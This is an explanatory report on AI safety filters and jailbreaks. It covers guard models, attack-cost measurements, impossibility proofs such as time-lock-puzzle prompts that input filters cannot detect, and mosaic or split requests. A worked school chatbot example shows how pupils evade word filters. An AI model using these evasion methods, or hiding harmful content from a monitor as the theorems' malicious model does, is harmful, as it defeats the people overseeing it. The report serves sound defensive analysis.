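# Can human-written safety filters keep pace with adversarial users, and can AI generate safeguards?

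## What a safety filter is and what keeping pace with attackers means

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce an answer to almost anything a user types. A few of those answers could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon, so developers add safety filters. A safety filter is a component separate from the model that inspects requests, answers or both, and blocks or reroutes exchanges it classifies as harmful. The simplest filters are lists of forbidden words. Many newer ones are themselves language models, usually called guard models.

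Some users try to get past safety filters with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to produce output that its safeguards should have blocked. When developers fix a filter, determined users look for another way around it. It is unclear whether filters based on human-written rules can keep up with these users, and whether AI systems can take over building the filters. People who debate these questions often mean different things by "human-written", "AI-generated" and "keeping pace".

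### One request through a deployed system

When a user asks a commercial chatbot for code that could serve to test a company's network or to break into it, an input filter checks the request before it reaches the model. In *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety design for small language models, for example, the filter combines a list of patterns typical of harmless questions, a list of patterns typical of harmful ones, and a classifier. A classifier is a trained model that assigns a label or score, here the probability that an exchange is harmful. The filter immediately admits any request that matches the harmless list, whatever score the classifier would give it. Otherwise, either the harmful list or the classifier can reject the request.

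A request that passes goes to the model, which may still refuse, because developers train models to decline dangerous requests. If the model answers, an output filter checks the answer. Some filters classify the finished answer. Others, as *SalamahBench* (2026) explains in its survey of guard models, classify each token (a word or piece of a word) as the model produces it, so the system can stop an answer midway.

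Running a large guard model on everything is slow and expensive, so developers often run a small filter first and use the large model only on what it flags. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), small, fast classifiers pick out exchanges related to biology or self-harm, and a larger model named Safety Reasoner reviews them. Safety reasoning still took as much as 16% of total computing power in some of the company's launches.

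A conversation can continue after a filter blocks a request. When a classifier stops a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's system notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

In account monitoring, the developer searches past conversations for patterns of misuse that no single exchange would reveal. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, trained staff assess the accounts that automated systems flag, and the company can revoke access. Monitoring can also affect later conversations, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as high risk than from other users.

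A filter is separate from the refusals trained into the model, though a blocked user may not be able to tell which one stopped the request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper, treats training as the first line of defence but finds it not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. It describes separate input and output classifiers as standard for the most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise counts external safeguards as a second line of defence, and says they are imperfect against attacks optimised to defeat them.

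A developer can repair a separate filter between model releases, whereas trained refusals change with every new model and can become stronger or weaker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two versions later, OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse and had to adjust the refusal boundaries of its new models, according to company safety documentation quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

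An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal signals as input instead of the text. It is a borderline case, but this report counts it as a filter because its developer can retrain it without retraining the model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the testing nonprofit FAR.AI, rates probes as harder to bypass than text-only filters in many cases, and the Google paper recommends them because they add less delay and cost.

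### What people write and what AI writes

A "human-written" filter can be a literal rule, meaning that someone writes a condition, such as a word list or a text pattern, and a program blocks whatever matches. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) puts a literal filter in front of a classifier. The filter blocks or passes each input without using a learned model. The classifier gives each input a score between 0 and 1, and the system blocks any input whose score exceeds a threshold, set so that at most 3% of harmless inputs exceed it. A literal rule is predictable, and anyone can look up why it fired, but it covers only the wordings its writer thought of. OpenAI (2025) still listed blocklists and hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files) among its guardrails, alongside reasoning models.

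A safety filter can also be a written policy that a model reads when it judges content. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy in ordinary prose and the content to judge, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. If the policy has a gap, a person can edit the text, and the change applies from the next request. A person writes the policy, but how it applies to an unusual case depends on the model.

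Finally, people may write a policy that reaches the filter only through training examples. In the older version of this method, staff collect thousands of examples and label them as safe or unsafe under the policy, and the classifier learns the policy from the labels. In a newer version, an AI system writes the examples from a constitution, which is a written list of allowed and disallowed content. Changing the policy in either version requires new examples and retraining, but OpenAI observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is given the policy directly.

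The claim that human-written filters cannot keep up may well hold for a word list but not for a classifier trained on data derived from a human-written policy. Real products also mix the methods. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) reviews, lets developers program their own rules in a special language, but its default defence against injected instructions classifies the user's intent.

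"AI-generated" is just as loose. An AI system may write:

- attacks, which show developers where a filter leaks;
- training examples, from which a classifier learns;
- rules, which a person can read and reject before they take effect;
- a whole safeguard, where the AI system also chooses what to check, by what method, and how to test the result.

These differ greatly in how much human judgement remains. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a guard model from the software company ServiceNow whose roughly 328,000 training examples are all synthetic data, meaning that AI systems wrote them. ServiceNow's researchers used language models to produce the unsafe content, discarded near-duplicates, and added typing errors and paraphrases so that the filter would depend less on exact wording. But people chose the 16 categories of harm, taking them from an earlier dataset, and designed the prompts that produced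 the examples, so it would be misleading to cite AprielGuard as a safeguard that AI designed.

### The four outcomes of a filter decision

A filter produces a false positive when it blocks a harmless exchange and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. Suppose a filter handles 10,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and it catches 95% of the harmful ones and blocks 3% of the harmless ones.

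| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchange | 95 (correct block) | 5 (false negative) | 100 |
| Harmless exchange | 297 (false positive) | 9,603 (correct pass) | 9,900 |

About three in four blocked exchanges are harmless, even though both error rates look small, because there is far more harmless traffic than harmful traffic. If harmful requests were rarer, that share would be even higher.

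The table assumes that everyone agrees on what is harmful, but in practice somebody has to decide what counts as harmful. For the cybersecurity filters on Fable 5, Anthropic defined four categories: prohibited uses, high-risk and low-risk "dual use" (work that serves both attackers and defenders), and benign uses. It then set the classifiers to block many low-risk dual-use requests as a buffer, which it calls the safety margin, so some of the false positives there are deliberate.

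Five misses in a hundred is also a more serious problem when users are adversarial, because attackers search for misses and can reuse the ones they find, whereas in ordinary traffic misses happen by accident. In 2025 OpenAI tested a monitor for biological and chemical risks on its models o3 and o4-mini, and it blocked 98.7% of risky prompts. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* notes that the test left out users who reword a blocked request and try again. If each try had an independent 1.3% chance of getting through, a user would have better than even odds of succeeding within 53 tries. Retries are not really independent, and a developer may ban the account long before then, but a block rate on a fixed set of prompts is still a poor measure of how well a filter stops a persistent user.

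### The main kinds of jailbreak

The explainer by Kumari, in *Explained*, covers most of the common techniques. In general terms they are:

- Rewording: the user puts a refused request in different words or presents it as a harmless task.
- Disguise: the user hides the meaning behind coded language, odd spelling or translation.
- Role-play: the user asks the model to answer as a character whom the usual restrictions do not bind.
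- Splitting a request: the user breaks a harmful task into smaller steps that look innocent separately.
- Many-turn steering: the user starts with ordinary questions and moves gradually towards the harmful one. Microsoft, which described a technique of this kind in 2024 under the name Crescendo, said it could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

Literal rules are the most vulnerable to rewording and disguise. Splitting and steering work against any filter that judges one message at a time, so FAR.AI recommends that filters take the conversation history into account.

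The term "jailbreak" describes how a request is phrased, regardless of whether its content is harmful. AprielGuard labels jailbreaks and harmful content separately, and its training data include about 21,000 examples that are adversarial in form but harmless in content. A filter that checks only for suspicious phrasing will wrongly block some of these and miss dangerous requests that are worded bluntly.

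Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only into the safety margin, narrow if it unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. FAR.AI calls an attack universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

### Keeping pace, as something one can measure

No filter for a capable model is likely to be free of jailbreaks, and Anthropic considers full robustness probably impossible. Since a standard of never being beaten would probably rule out every filter, a more useful definition of keeping pace compares how fast new bypasses appear, weighted by the harm each permits, with how fast the developer notices and repairs them.

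A standard result from queueing theory, Little's law, ties these together. The average number of bypasses open at any moment equals the rate at which new ones appear multiplied by the average time each stays open:

open bypasses = new bypasses per month × (months to notice + months to repair)

If attackers find four new bypasses a month and each stays open for half a month, two are open on an average day. If attackers start finding bypasses twice as fast, the developer has to close them in half the time to keep that number at two. Weighting each open bypass by its harm gives a measure of exposure, and a filter keeps pace if its exposure does not grow over time. The share of harmless exchanges it blocks must not grow either, because a filter that blocks everything has no open bypasses. Closing a bypass can mean blocking more harmless exchanges. For example, the classifier that Anthropic trained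 in June 2026 to close a reported bypass of Fable 5 also flagged more routine coding work.

All four quantities are hard to observe. The closest public proxy for the rate of new bypasses is the cost of finding one. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled and 500 expert-guided attacks against each of four leading models, and reported the results in a press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break, at about $58 for a working universal jailbreak, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at about $278. The search found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, so by this method one would cost an attacker more than $14,200. The attacks combined techniques that were already public, so a determined attacker could do at least this well. Time to a first bypass is a poor proxy. SC Media reported that the UK AI Security Institute got past Fable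 5's safeguards for single questions on software vulnerabilities within a few hours, but the institute warned against reading the time as a measure of relative robustness.

Developers are only now agreeing on a scale for harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, has released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework for cybersecurity. It scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four criteria: the capability gained, the scope of that capability, the ease of deployment and the ease of discovery. Capability gain counts most. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that this gain is measured against what other available tools can do, so the baseline changes as those tools change. In an example from Anthropic's earlier draft of a similar scale, a jailbreak that led a model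 to the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could find it, would rate as severe. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Exposure can therefore fall even if nobody fixes anything. The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

Time to notice is probably the least reliable number. It should be measured from when a bypass first works for somebody, but a developer usually knows only when it heard about the bypass. The average also leaves out bypasses that attackers keep secret, so it looks better than it should. Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete way for outsiders to report bypasses, and that developers set their own timetable for repairs.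 He leads FAR.AI, which reports such findings as part of its work, so he has both direct experience and a stake in the matter.

All of this measures catching up, which means closing a bypass after somebody has found it. A developer whose own testers find the bypass first can bring the exposure close to zero, but the repair still follows the discovery. It is harder to anticipate an attack, which means blocking a technique that nobody had tried when the developer built the filter. OpenAI's regression tests on Astra replay the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, so a perfect score shows that those bypasses remain closed. To measure anticipation, a tester would have to freeze a filter on some date and attack it with techniques that appeared later. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, which is evidence that it caught up with that technique but doesn't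 show how it would do against the next one.

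## Deciding what a filter can be asked to achieve

A mathematical proof could in principle show that a filter will withstand even techniques nobody has invented yet. However, researchers who looked for guarantees have mostly proved that certain guarantees cannot exist. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) reviewed such theorems in *Impossibility Results in AI* and concluded that some rule out a 100% guarantee of security, while others are too specific or rest on unstated assumptions that limit their use. Whoever sets the goal for a filter therefore needs to know what each theorem assumes.

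### A fast filter in front of a slow model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models no fast input filter can work. Their theorem has four assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model, as owners usually want.
- The filter treats the model as a black box. Its builders may try prompts on the model and watch what happens, but the filter cannot see the model's internals.
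- The filter is useful. Ball and colleagues imagine a program that writes a great variety of innocent prompts, as honest users would, and they require the filter to accept these with high probability. Without this condition the theorem would be false, because nobody can beat a filter that blocks everything.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of computing time to solve, however many computers work on it at once.

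If all four hold, there is a model for which harmful prompts can be written so that the filter cannot tell them from innocent ones.

The puzzle in the proof dates from 1996 and relies on repeated squaring. In a toy example with the primes 7 and 11, whose product is 77, the solver starts from 2 and squares ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, so the solution is 16. Someone who knows the two primes can skip the repeated squaring. Ten squarings raise the starting number to the power 2^10, or 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves 4, and 2^4 is 16. With very large primes, nobody knows a practical way to recover them from their product, so everyone except the puzzle's maker has to do the squarings one after another. Cryptographers have worked with this assumption for decades but have not proved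 it.

The proof then goes as follows:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request, with the puzzle's solution as the key. After some processing, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits to anyone who has not solved the puzzle.
2. The attacker runs the program that writes innocent prompts. The program chooses each word partly at random, and the attacker feeds it the disguised digits in place of random ones. The result reads like an ordinary prompt.
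3. The filter inspects the prompt. To recognise it as harmful, the filter would have to tell the disguised digits from truly random ones, and it does not have time to solve the puzzle.
4. The model works back from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

A filter that blocked these prompts would have to block innocent ones almost as often, and then it would no longer be useful.

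### What the theorem leaves open

No ordinary model carries out the last step. Ball and colleagues constructed a model that does, and they concede that its behaviour may look contrived. Ball, Gluch and colleagues argue in the peer-reviewed version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), that one such model is enough, because an outside body that filters models it cannot inspect needs a method that works on all of them. That is a good reply for a regulator to give, but a developer only needs a filter that works on its own model, and it knows a good deal about how it trained that model.

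The idea has had some success in practice. *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) reports that researchers later hid requests in a much simpler puzzle, which models could solve but their filters could not, and got forbidden answers from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. But Ball and colleagues describe the same experiment as an attack on safeguards trained into those models, so it is weak evidence about separate filters. The Quanta article also concludes that the mathematical results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology, which goes well beyond the theorem.

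The theorem applies only when the filter runs for far less time than the model. It covers filters whose running time stays below t^ε, where t is roughly the model's running time and ε is some unspecified number between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters that take fewer than about a million. Ball and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, has about 12 billion parameters and that the largest commercial models are significantly larger. But a guard model a tenth or a hundredth the size of the main model isn't nearly weak enough for the theorem to apply. Such guard models could still fail, since the squaring puzzle may well resist stronger filters than the theorem requires, but the theorem doesn't settle whether they would.

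The theorem also applies only to input filters. The constructed model answers the hidden request in plain language, so an output filter could still catch the answer. The theorem does not cover activation probes, which read the model's internal signals.

In the 2026 version of their paper, Ball and colleagues conclude that resources for safety must match or exceed resources for capability. This is hard to derive from the theorem, which compares the running times of two programs, not spending on safety and capability. The theorem also doesn't establish that a filter as powerful as the model would succeed. The 2025 version raises another difficulty with such a filter: its owner would have to make sure the filter itself was safe, and could then use it in place of the model.

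### Answers whose harm does not show in the text

Output filters have more information than input filters because they see the answer as well as the request. Ball and colleagues proved a separate result for them, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. A malicious model hides harmful content in an innocent-looking answer, encoded in a puzzle that would take any realistic filter too long to solve. The harm appears only after the answer is released, for instance when a user with plenty of time solves the puzzle, and neither the model nor the filter can observe this in advance.

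Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise, so their result matters only where harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of clients. An owner can reasonably expect an output filter to detect plain instructions for making a weapon, but not to predict every consequence of a business plan.

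### What the comparison with Gödel carries

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, makes the broader claim that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt can defeat it. Apostol Vassilev is a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which announced the paper as a mathematical proof that builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 work. Gödel showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

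In the preprint, Vassilev uses a later form of Gödel's theorem, by Gregory Chaitin, about the length of computer programs. The argument concerns the statement "every program that prints this prompt is longer than n bits", where n is a large number. The statement is true of infinitely many prompts, because there are only finitely many short programs and each prints at most one prompt. If a checker, meaning any program that verifies proofs, could confirm the statement for some prompt, another program could search through all prompts and proofs, stop at the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof, and print it. This search program has a fixed length plus the roughly log₂ n bits needed to write down n, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. But it would print a prompt that, according to the proof, only programs longer than n bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker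 can never confirm the statement, even where it is true.

However, this unprovable truth is about how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether it is harmful. A filter can block a text without finding the shortest program that prints it. Vassilev even takes the prompts in the proof from the set that the policy already blocks. The proof does not support his conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

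Vassilev's theorem applies even to a filter that blocks everything, although no prompt can get past such a filter. His paper defines an aligned system as one that processes acceptable prompts and blocks undesirable ones, but the proof never uses the requirement to process acceptable prompts. The version for prompts of limited length has an additional flaw. In one of its two cases, the statement that the checker fails to confirm is false, so failing to confirm it is not a shortcoming.

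The comparison with Gödel suggests that finite rules may have blind spots when they face endless variety, but it doesn't prove that filters have them. Vassilev's better evidence comes from the ambiguity of language. A question about how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief, and the context may not reveal which. That is a good reason to expect holes in any useful set of rules, but finding out how large they are requires measurement.

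Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, use a theorem that bears more directly on harm. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no procedure can decide for every computer program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. No filter can therefore sort all programs correctly into malware and non-malware. A filter could still catch all malware by blocking every program it was unsure about, so the theorem guarantees some errors but doesn't determine their kind or number. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, but they cite malware detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice.

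Glukhov and colleagues also give an argument about output filters that does hold for texts of limited length. Suppose that a model can apply any reversible code a user describes, and that the filter has no information about which codes the user can undo. Then any innocent text might be a forbidden text in code. A filter that had to stop every coded version of a forbidden text would have to block everything, and the only alternative is to permit everything. This standard is very strict, and the argument applies to filters that check only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues exempt filters that check the request and the answer together, since these might detect the user's description of the code.

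### Harmful goals made of harmless questions

Splitting a request can defeat even a filter that judges every message correctly. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. Ransomware, for example, consists of functions that each have ordinary uses, so a user can request them in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards.

However, the user has to know what to ask for and how the parts fit together. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of the alphabet. A model will supply every letter, but only someone who already knows a forbidden text can put the letters in the right order. Splitting therefore helps a competent programmer who wants to save time much more than it helps a novice. The model may also supply the overall plan, in which case the novice gains more.

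A filter that permits even two different answers could in theory leak any text, because a user could have the model spell it out in binary, with one answer standing for 0 and the other for 1. At eight digits per character, a text of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 queries, and the model would have to get every digit right. The attack is absurdly impractical, and anyone who looked at the account would notice it.

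To rule out mosaics completely, a provider could restrict users to requests and answers it has approved in advance, and check every combination. Glukhov and colleagues compare the result to a large lookup table. They prefer to treat misuse as a computer security problem. Unsolvable problems are common in that field, and defenders manage them by controlling who has access and monitoring what users do. Harmful goals spread over many conversations are therefore a job for account monitoring, and it would be unfair to judge a filter by whether it catches them.

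### One success in many tries

Even if a bypass exists, somebody has to find it. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n tries fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a filter stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once within 1,000 tries and a 95% chance within 3,000. If the filter let through only a tenth as many attempts, the attacker would need about ten times as many tries for the same chance of success. No block rate below 100% guarantees that an attacker who keeps trying will fail.

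But the formula assumes that p is the same for every request. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined data from repeated attempts to get Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B to comply with 159 harmful requests. For each request, the success rate rose with the number of tries as the formula predicts. For most of the models, the average over all requests rose much more slowly, because some requests had a chance of success so close to zero that they took very many tries to succeed. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which complied with every request within the permitted number of tries and whose average rose faster.

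A made-up example shows how much this can matter. In both columns below, the average chance of success on a single try is 0.1%.

| Tries per request | Every request has p = 0.001 | Half have p = 0.002, half never succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 50% |

An owner who knows only the average block rate cannot tell these two filters apart, although the second protects half of the requests completely.

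The assumption that tries are independent is also doubtful. Many classifiers give the same text the same score every time, so resending a blocked prompt achieves nothing, and slight variations on a failed idea will mostly fail for the same reason. With such repetition, 1,000 tries are worth fewer than 1,000 independent ones. But an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on later tries than on the first. The formula is more useful as a warning that a small p is not enough than as a forecast of how long a filter will last.

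### What each side has in its favour

People often say the contest is unequal because an attacker needs only one hole, so the defender has to close them all. This is largely true. The attacker chooses the time and the method, can draw on all of human language, and can keep a discovery secret or share it with thousands of others. The defender has to repair a hole without blocking honest users whose writing looks similar.

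The picture changes when the model runs on the developer's own servers, where the defender has several advantages:

- Sight of the traffic. A burglar can practise on a lock at home, but someone attacking a hosted filter has to practise on the real one, and every failed try leaves a record. Attackers can respond by spreading their tries over many accounts.
- Bans. Suppose the developer closes an account after ten blocked tries. With p = 0.001, each account has about a 1% chance of success before it closes, so the attacker needs about 100 accounts on average. How much that hurts depends on how hard it is to open an account.
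- Rate limits. At 100 tries a day, 1,000 tries take ten days, during which the developer may notice the attempt or change the filter.
- The attacker's need for many correct answers. A serious project may require 20 separate answers. If the attacker has a 95% chance of extracting each one, the chance of getting all 20 is only 36%. Some of the answers may also be wrong, and an attacker who lacks the expertise to write them probably lacks the expertise to check them.

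A universal jailbreak removes most of the last advantage, because the attacker only has to find it once and can then ask all 20 questions. This gives an owner reason to care much more about universal jailbreaks than about single leaks. Nothing on the list helps with a model whose weights anyone can download, since users can run it without the filter.

### Making an attack cost more than it yields

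According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, Vassilev said the aim is a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources." Rather than asking for perfect filters, he recommends that red teams search constantly for new adversarial prompts, that developers update the guardrails against each one they find, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This advice would be sound even if his proof were wrong. The proof gives attackers no method for constructing such prompts, and Vassilev argues that updating the rules makes their work harder, because prompts that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones.

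The repeated-tries formula can be used to estimate roughly what an attack costs. If each try costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a first success is c/p. Suppose an account costs $20 and lasts ten tries, so each try costs $2. With p = 0.001, a bypass costs about $2,000. If the bypass is then worth $100 a day to the attacker, it pays for itself after 20 days. If the developer reliably closes bypasses within two weeks, the attacker loses money on average. These figures are invented, but they show that the developer doesn't have to rely on the filter alone. Halving p raises the cost of a bypass as much as doubling the cost of an account, and faster repair can be as effective as either.

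The calculation changes when users share a bypass. If 50 users each gain $100 a day from the same one, the group recovers the $2,000 within a day, and few developers could repair a filter that fast. Attackers gain little from an answer that any search engine would supply, so the filter's owner gains little by making that answer expensive to get.

An attack that costs more than it yields will put off somebody who wants money, but not somebody who wants to kill a large number of people and would spend everything they had to do it. For the worst categories of harm, the owner therefore has to aim, as Vassilev does, to make an attack cost more than the attacker has. A filter that costs $50,000 to beat could stop most individuals, though no filter is likely to stop a government. So an owner can set a goal for each category of harm by naming the attackers it wants to stop, the amount they should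 have to spend, and the share of harmless requests it is willing to block.

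## Writing the rules by hand

After an owner decides whom a filter should stop, someone has to write down what it should block. Suppose a school runs a chatbot that helps pupils revise. Teachers also use it to mark papers, so it has access to Friday's biology exam and the answer key. The school wants a filter that stops the chatbot from giving pupils the exam answers.

### Word lists and patterns

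Anyone writing a literal rule has to specify which words to look for, whether other forms of a word count, and which words must occur together. The school starts by blocking any message that contains both "exam" and "answer", with any ending on either word. This rule correctly blocks "What are the answers to Friday's exam?"

A pupil then asks what to write for question 4 on Friday's test. The message contains neither "exam" nor "answer", so it passes. The school expands each word into a group, with "exam", "test" and "quiz" in one and "answer", "write", "solution" and "key" in the other. It now blocks any message that contains a word from each group.

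Another pupil asks for the answers in Spanish. The school could translate its list, but the chatbot works in dozens of languages, so the school blocks every message not in English.

A third pupil splits the request over three messages: "I have a question about Friday's exam", "It's number 4" and "Is it B?" None of the messages contains a word from the second group, so the rule would miss the request even if it searched the whole conversation. In response, the school blocks every message that mentions an exam, a test or a quiz.

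Here is what the rule and its patches do to twelve legitimate questions, all invented:

| Rule | Legitimate questions newly blocked | Total blocked, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| "Exam" together with "answer" | How long should my answers be in the exam? Where are the answers to last year's exam? | 2 |
| Synonyms added | May I write in pencil in the exam? Is there an answer key for the practice quiz? Can you test me on the lock-and-key model of enzymes? | 5 |
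| English only | ¿Qué es la fotosíntesis? Que fait une mitochondrie ? | 7 |
| No mention of exams, tests or quizzes | When is the biology exam? Which chapters does the exam cover? Can you test me on photosynthesis? | 10 |

Only "What does a mitochondrion do?" and "What happens to a cell in a salt solution?" still get through. The list includes a lot of exam talk, so a real school would probably see a smaller share blocked, but pupils do want to talk about exams in exam week. The last patch also hasn't closed the gap, because the third pupil can open with "I have a question about Friday" and continue as before.

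The school could instead block any chatbot reply that contains a phrase from the answer key. But if the answer to question 4 is "mitochondrion", that rule blocks an ordinary biology lesson. It also misses the split request, since the reply to "Is it B?" is just "Yes".

A teacher could change a word list in minutes, and the change takes effect as soon as the program loads the new list. However, the filter catches almost nothing beyond the listed words and their endings, so the school has to update the list for each new wording.

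### Why the chatbot can follow what the list misses

The disguises were useful to the pupils only because the chatbot could decode them. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave an early explanation of how safeguards can miss requests that a model understands. They studied the refusals that developers train into models, not separate filters. Developers first train a model on a huge, varied body of text, then teach it to refuse harmful requests using a much smaller set of examples. The model learns languages, codes and odd formats in the first stage, but the refusal examples cover few of them, so a harmful request in an uncovered form can get an answer. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalization.

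Wei and colleagues tested the idea on models including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Some of their attacks used mismatched generalization, and others used the conflict between training a model to follow instructions and training it to refuse. The attacks got answers to all 32 harmful requests that the researchers had adapted from the developers' red-teaming, and to over 96% of all the requests they tried. Those models are long out of date, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence for the same explanation from attacks that combine techniques the model resists when each is used alone.

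The explanation applies even more strongly to a word list, which cannot interpret language at all. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They also doubt that larger models will solve the problem, because a larger model may learn more forms that the safety training does not cover. Likewise, a model that learns another language can respond to more requests that a fixed word list misses.

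But a weaker filter can still block whatever it cannot read. The school's English-only patch did this, and it also blocked the pupils who wrote in Spanish and French.

### Known harm in a new form, and new harm in an ordinary form

The school had foreseen that pupils would ask for exam answers, but not that they would paraphrase the request, translate it or split it up. These are new forms of a known harm, so a filter that works on meaning could catch them without any change to the rule.

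Suppose a pupil asks, "What grade did Maya get?" The chatbot marks papers, so it can look this up. The request is in plain English, with nothing disguised, but even a filter that understood language perfectly would let it through, because no rule mentions grades. A person, or perhaps an AI system, has to notice this new kind of harm and write a rule against it.

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) mentions a real case in which Air Canada's chatbot mistakenly offered customers refunds and a tribunal held the company responsible. Guard models usually come with categories such as violence and self-harm, none of which covers an unauthorised refund. One more sentence in a guard model's policy might have prevented the mistake, but better language skills would not have.

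So a rule has to cover more than its exact wording to handle new forms, and people have to be able to add rules quickly to handle new harms. Word lists are quick to update but handle new forms poorly.

### Programmed dialogue rules

NeMo Guardrails, which the chip company NVIDIA released in 2023, was an early attempt to make hand-written rules cover more messages. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) explains that a developer gives each kind of message a short name, such as "ask for exam answer", and writes a few sample phrasings of it. The developer also writes a flow, which specifies what the chatbot should do when such a message arrives.

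The toolkit then handles each message in three steps:

1. It finds the stored phrasings closest in meaning to the message and shows them to a language model, which names the kind of message.
2. If the name matches a flow, the program takes the next step from that flow. If no flow matches, the language model chooses the next step.
3. The language model writes the reply.

The school would no longer have to guess every wording, because the language model can recognise paraphrases of the samples. A developer can fix a miss by adding a phrasing or a flow, without retraining any model. But a message that matches no flow goes to the language model, so new harms still get through.

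Rebedea and colleagues measured how often the first step gave the right name, using 231 banking messages of 77 kinds and 226 small-talk messages of 76 kinds. With OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the language model, accuracy depended heavily on the number of sample phrasings:

| Sample phrasings per kind of message | Banking | Small talk |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 65% |
| Three | 65% | 82% |
| All available | 77% | 89% |

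Even at its best, the system gave nearly a quarter of the banking messages the wrong name, though none of these messages came from someone trying to hide what they meant. With gpt-3.5-turbo it got only 38% of the banking messages right, because that model often made up its own names and the toolkit looked for an exact match. Literal matching had failed again, this time on the names the model produced. When Rebedea and colleagues accepted names with a similar meaning, accuracy rose to 73%.

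The toolkit also offered two ready-made moderation checks. One asks a language model a yes/no question about the user's message, and the other asks one about the reply. In a test on 100 harmful and 100 helpful prompts, text-davinci-003 alone declined 24% of the harmful ones. With both checks, the system blocked 97% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the helpful ones. This is a big improvement for two short questions, but the harmful prompts came from an existing collection, so nobody had designed them to beat these checks.

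Even this check depended on a literal rule. The code, which Rebedea and colleagues printed in an appendix, prompts the model to judge whether a reply is legal, ethical and harmless, then searches the model's answer for the letters "no". The answer "Yes, nothing here is harmful" contains those letters in "nothing", so the program would have removed a harmless reply. The prompt included an instruction to answer only yes or no, which presumably made this rare.

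The three steps also roughly tripled the cost and delay of each reply. Rebedea and colleagues recommend against using the toolkit as the only safeguard, especially for safety rules.

### Policies that a guard model reads

Some guard models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, take a written policy as input. The policy writer no longer has to guess which words people will use, but must define terms precisely enough for the model to apply them. Anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in two sizes.

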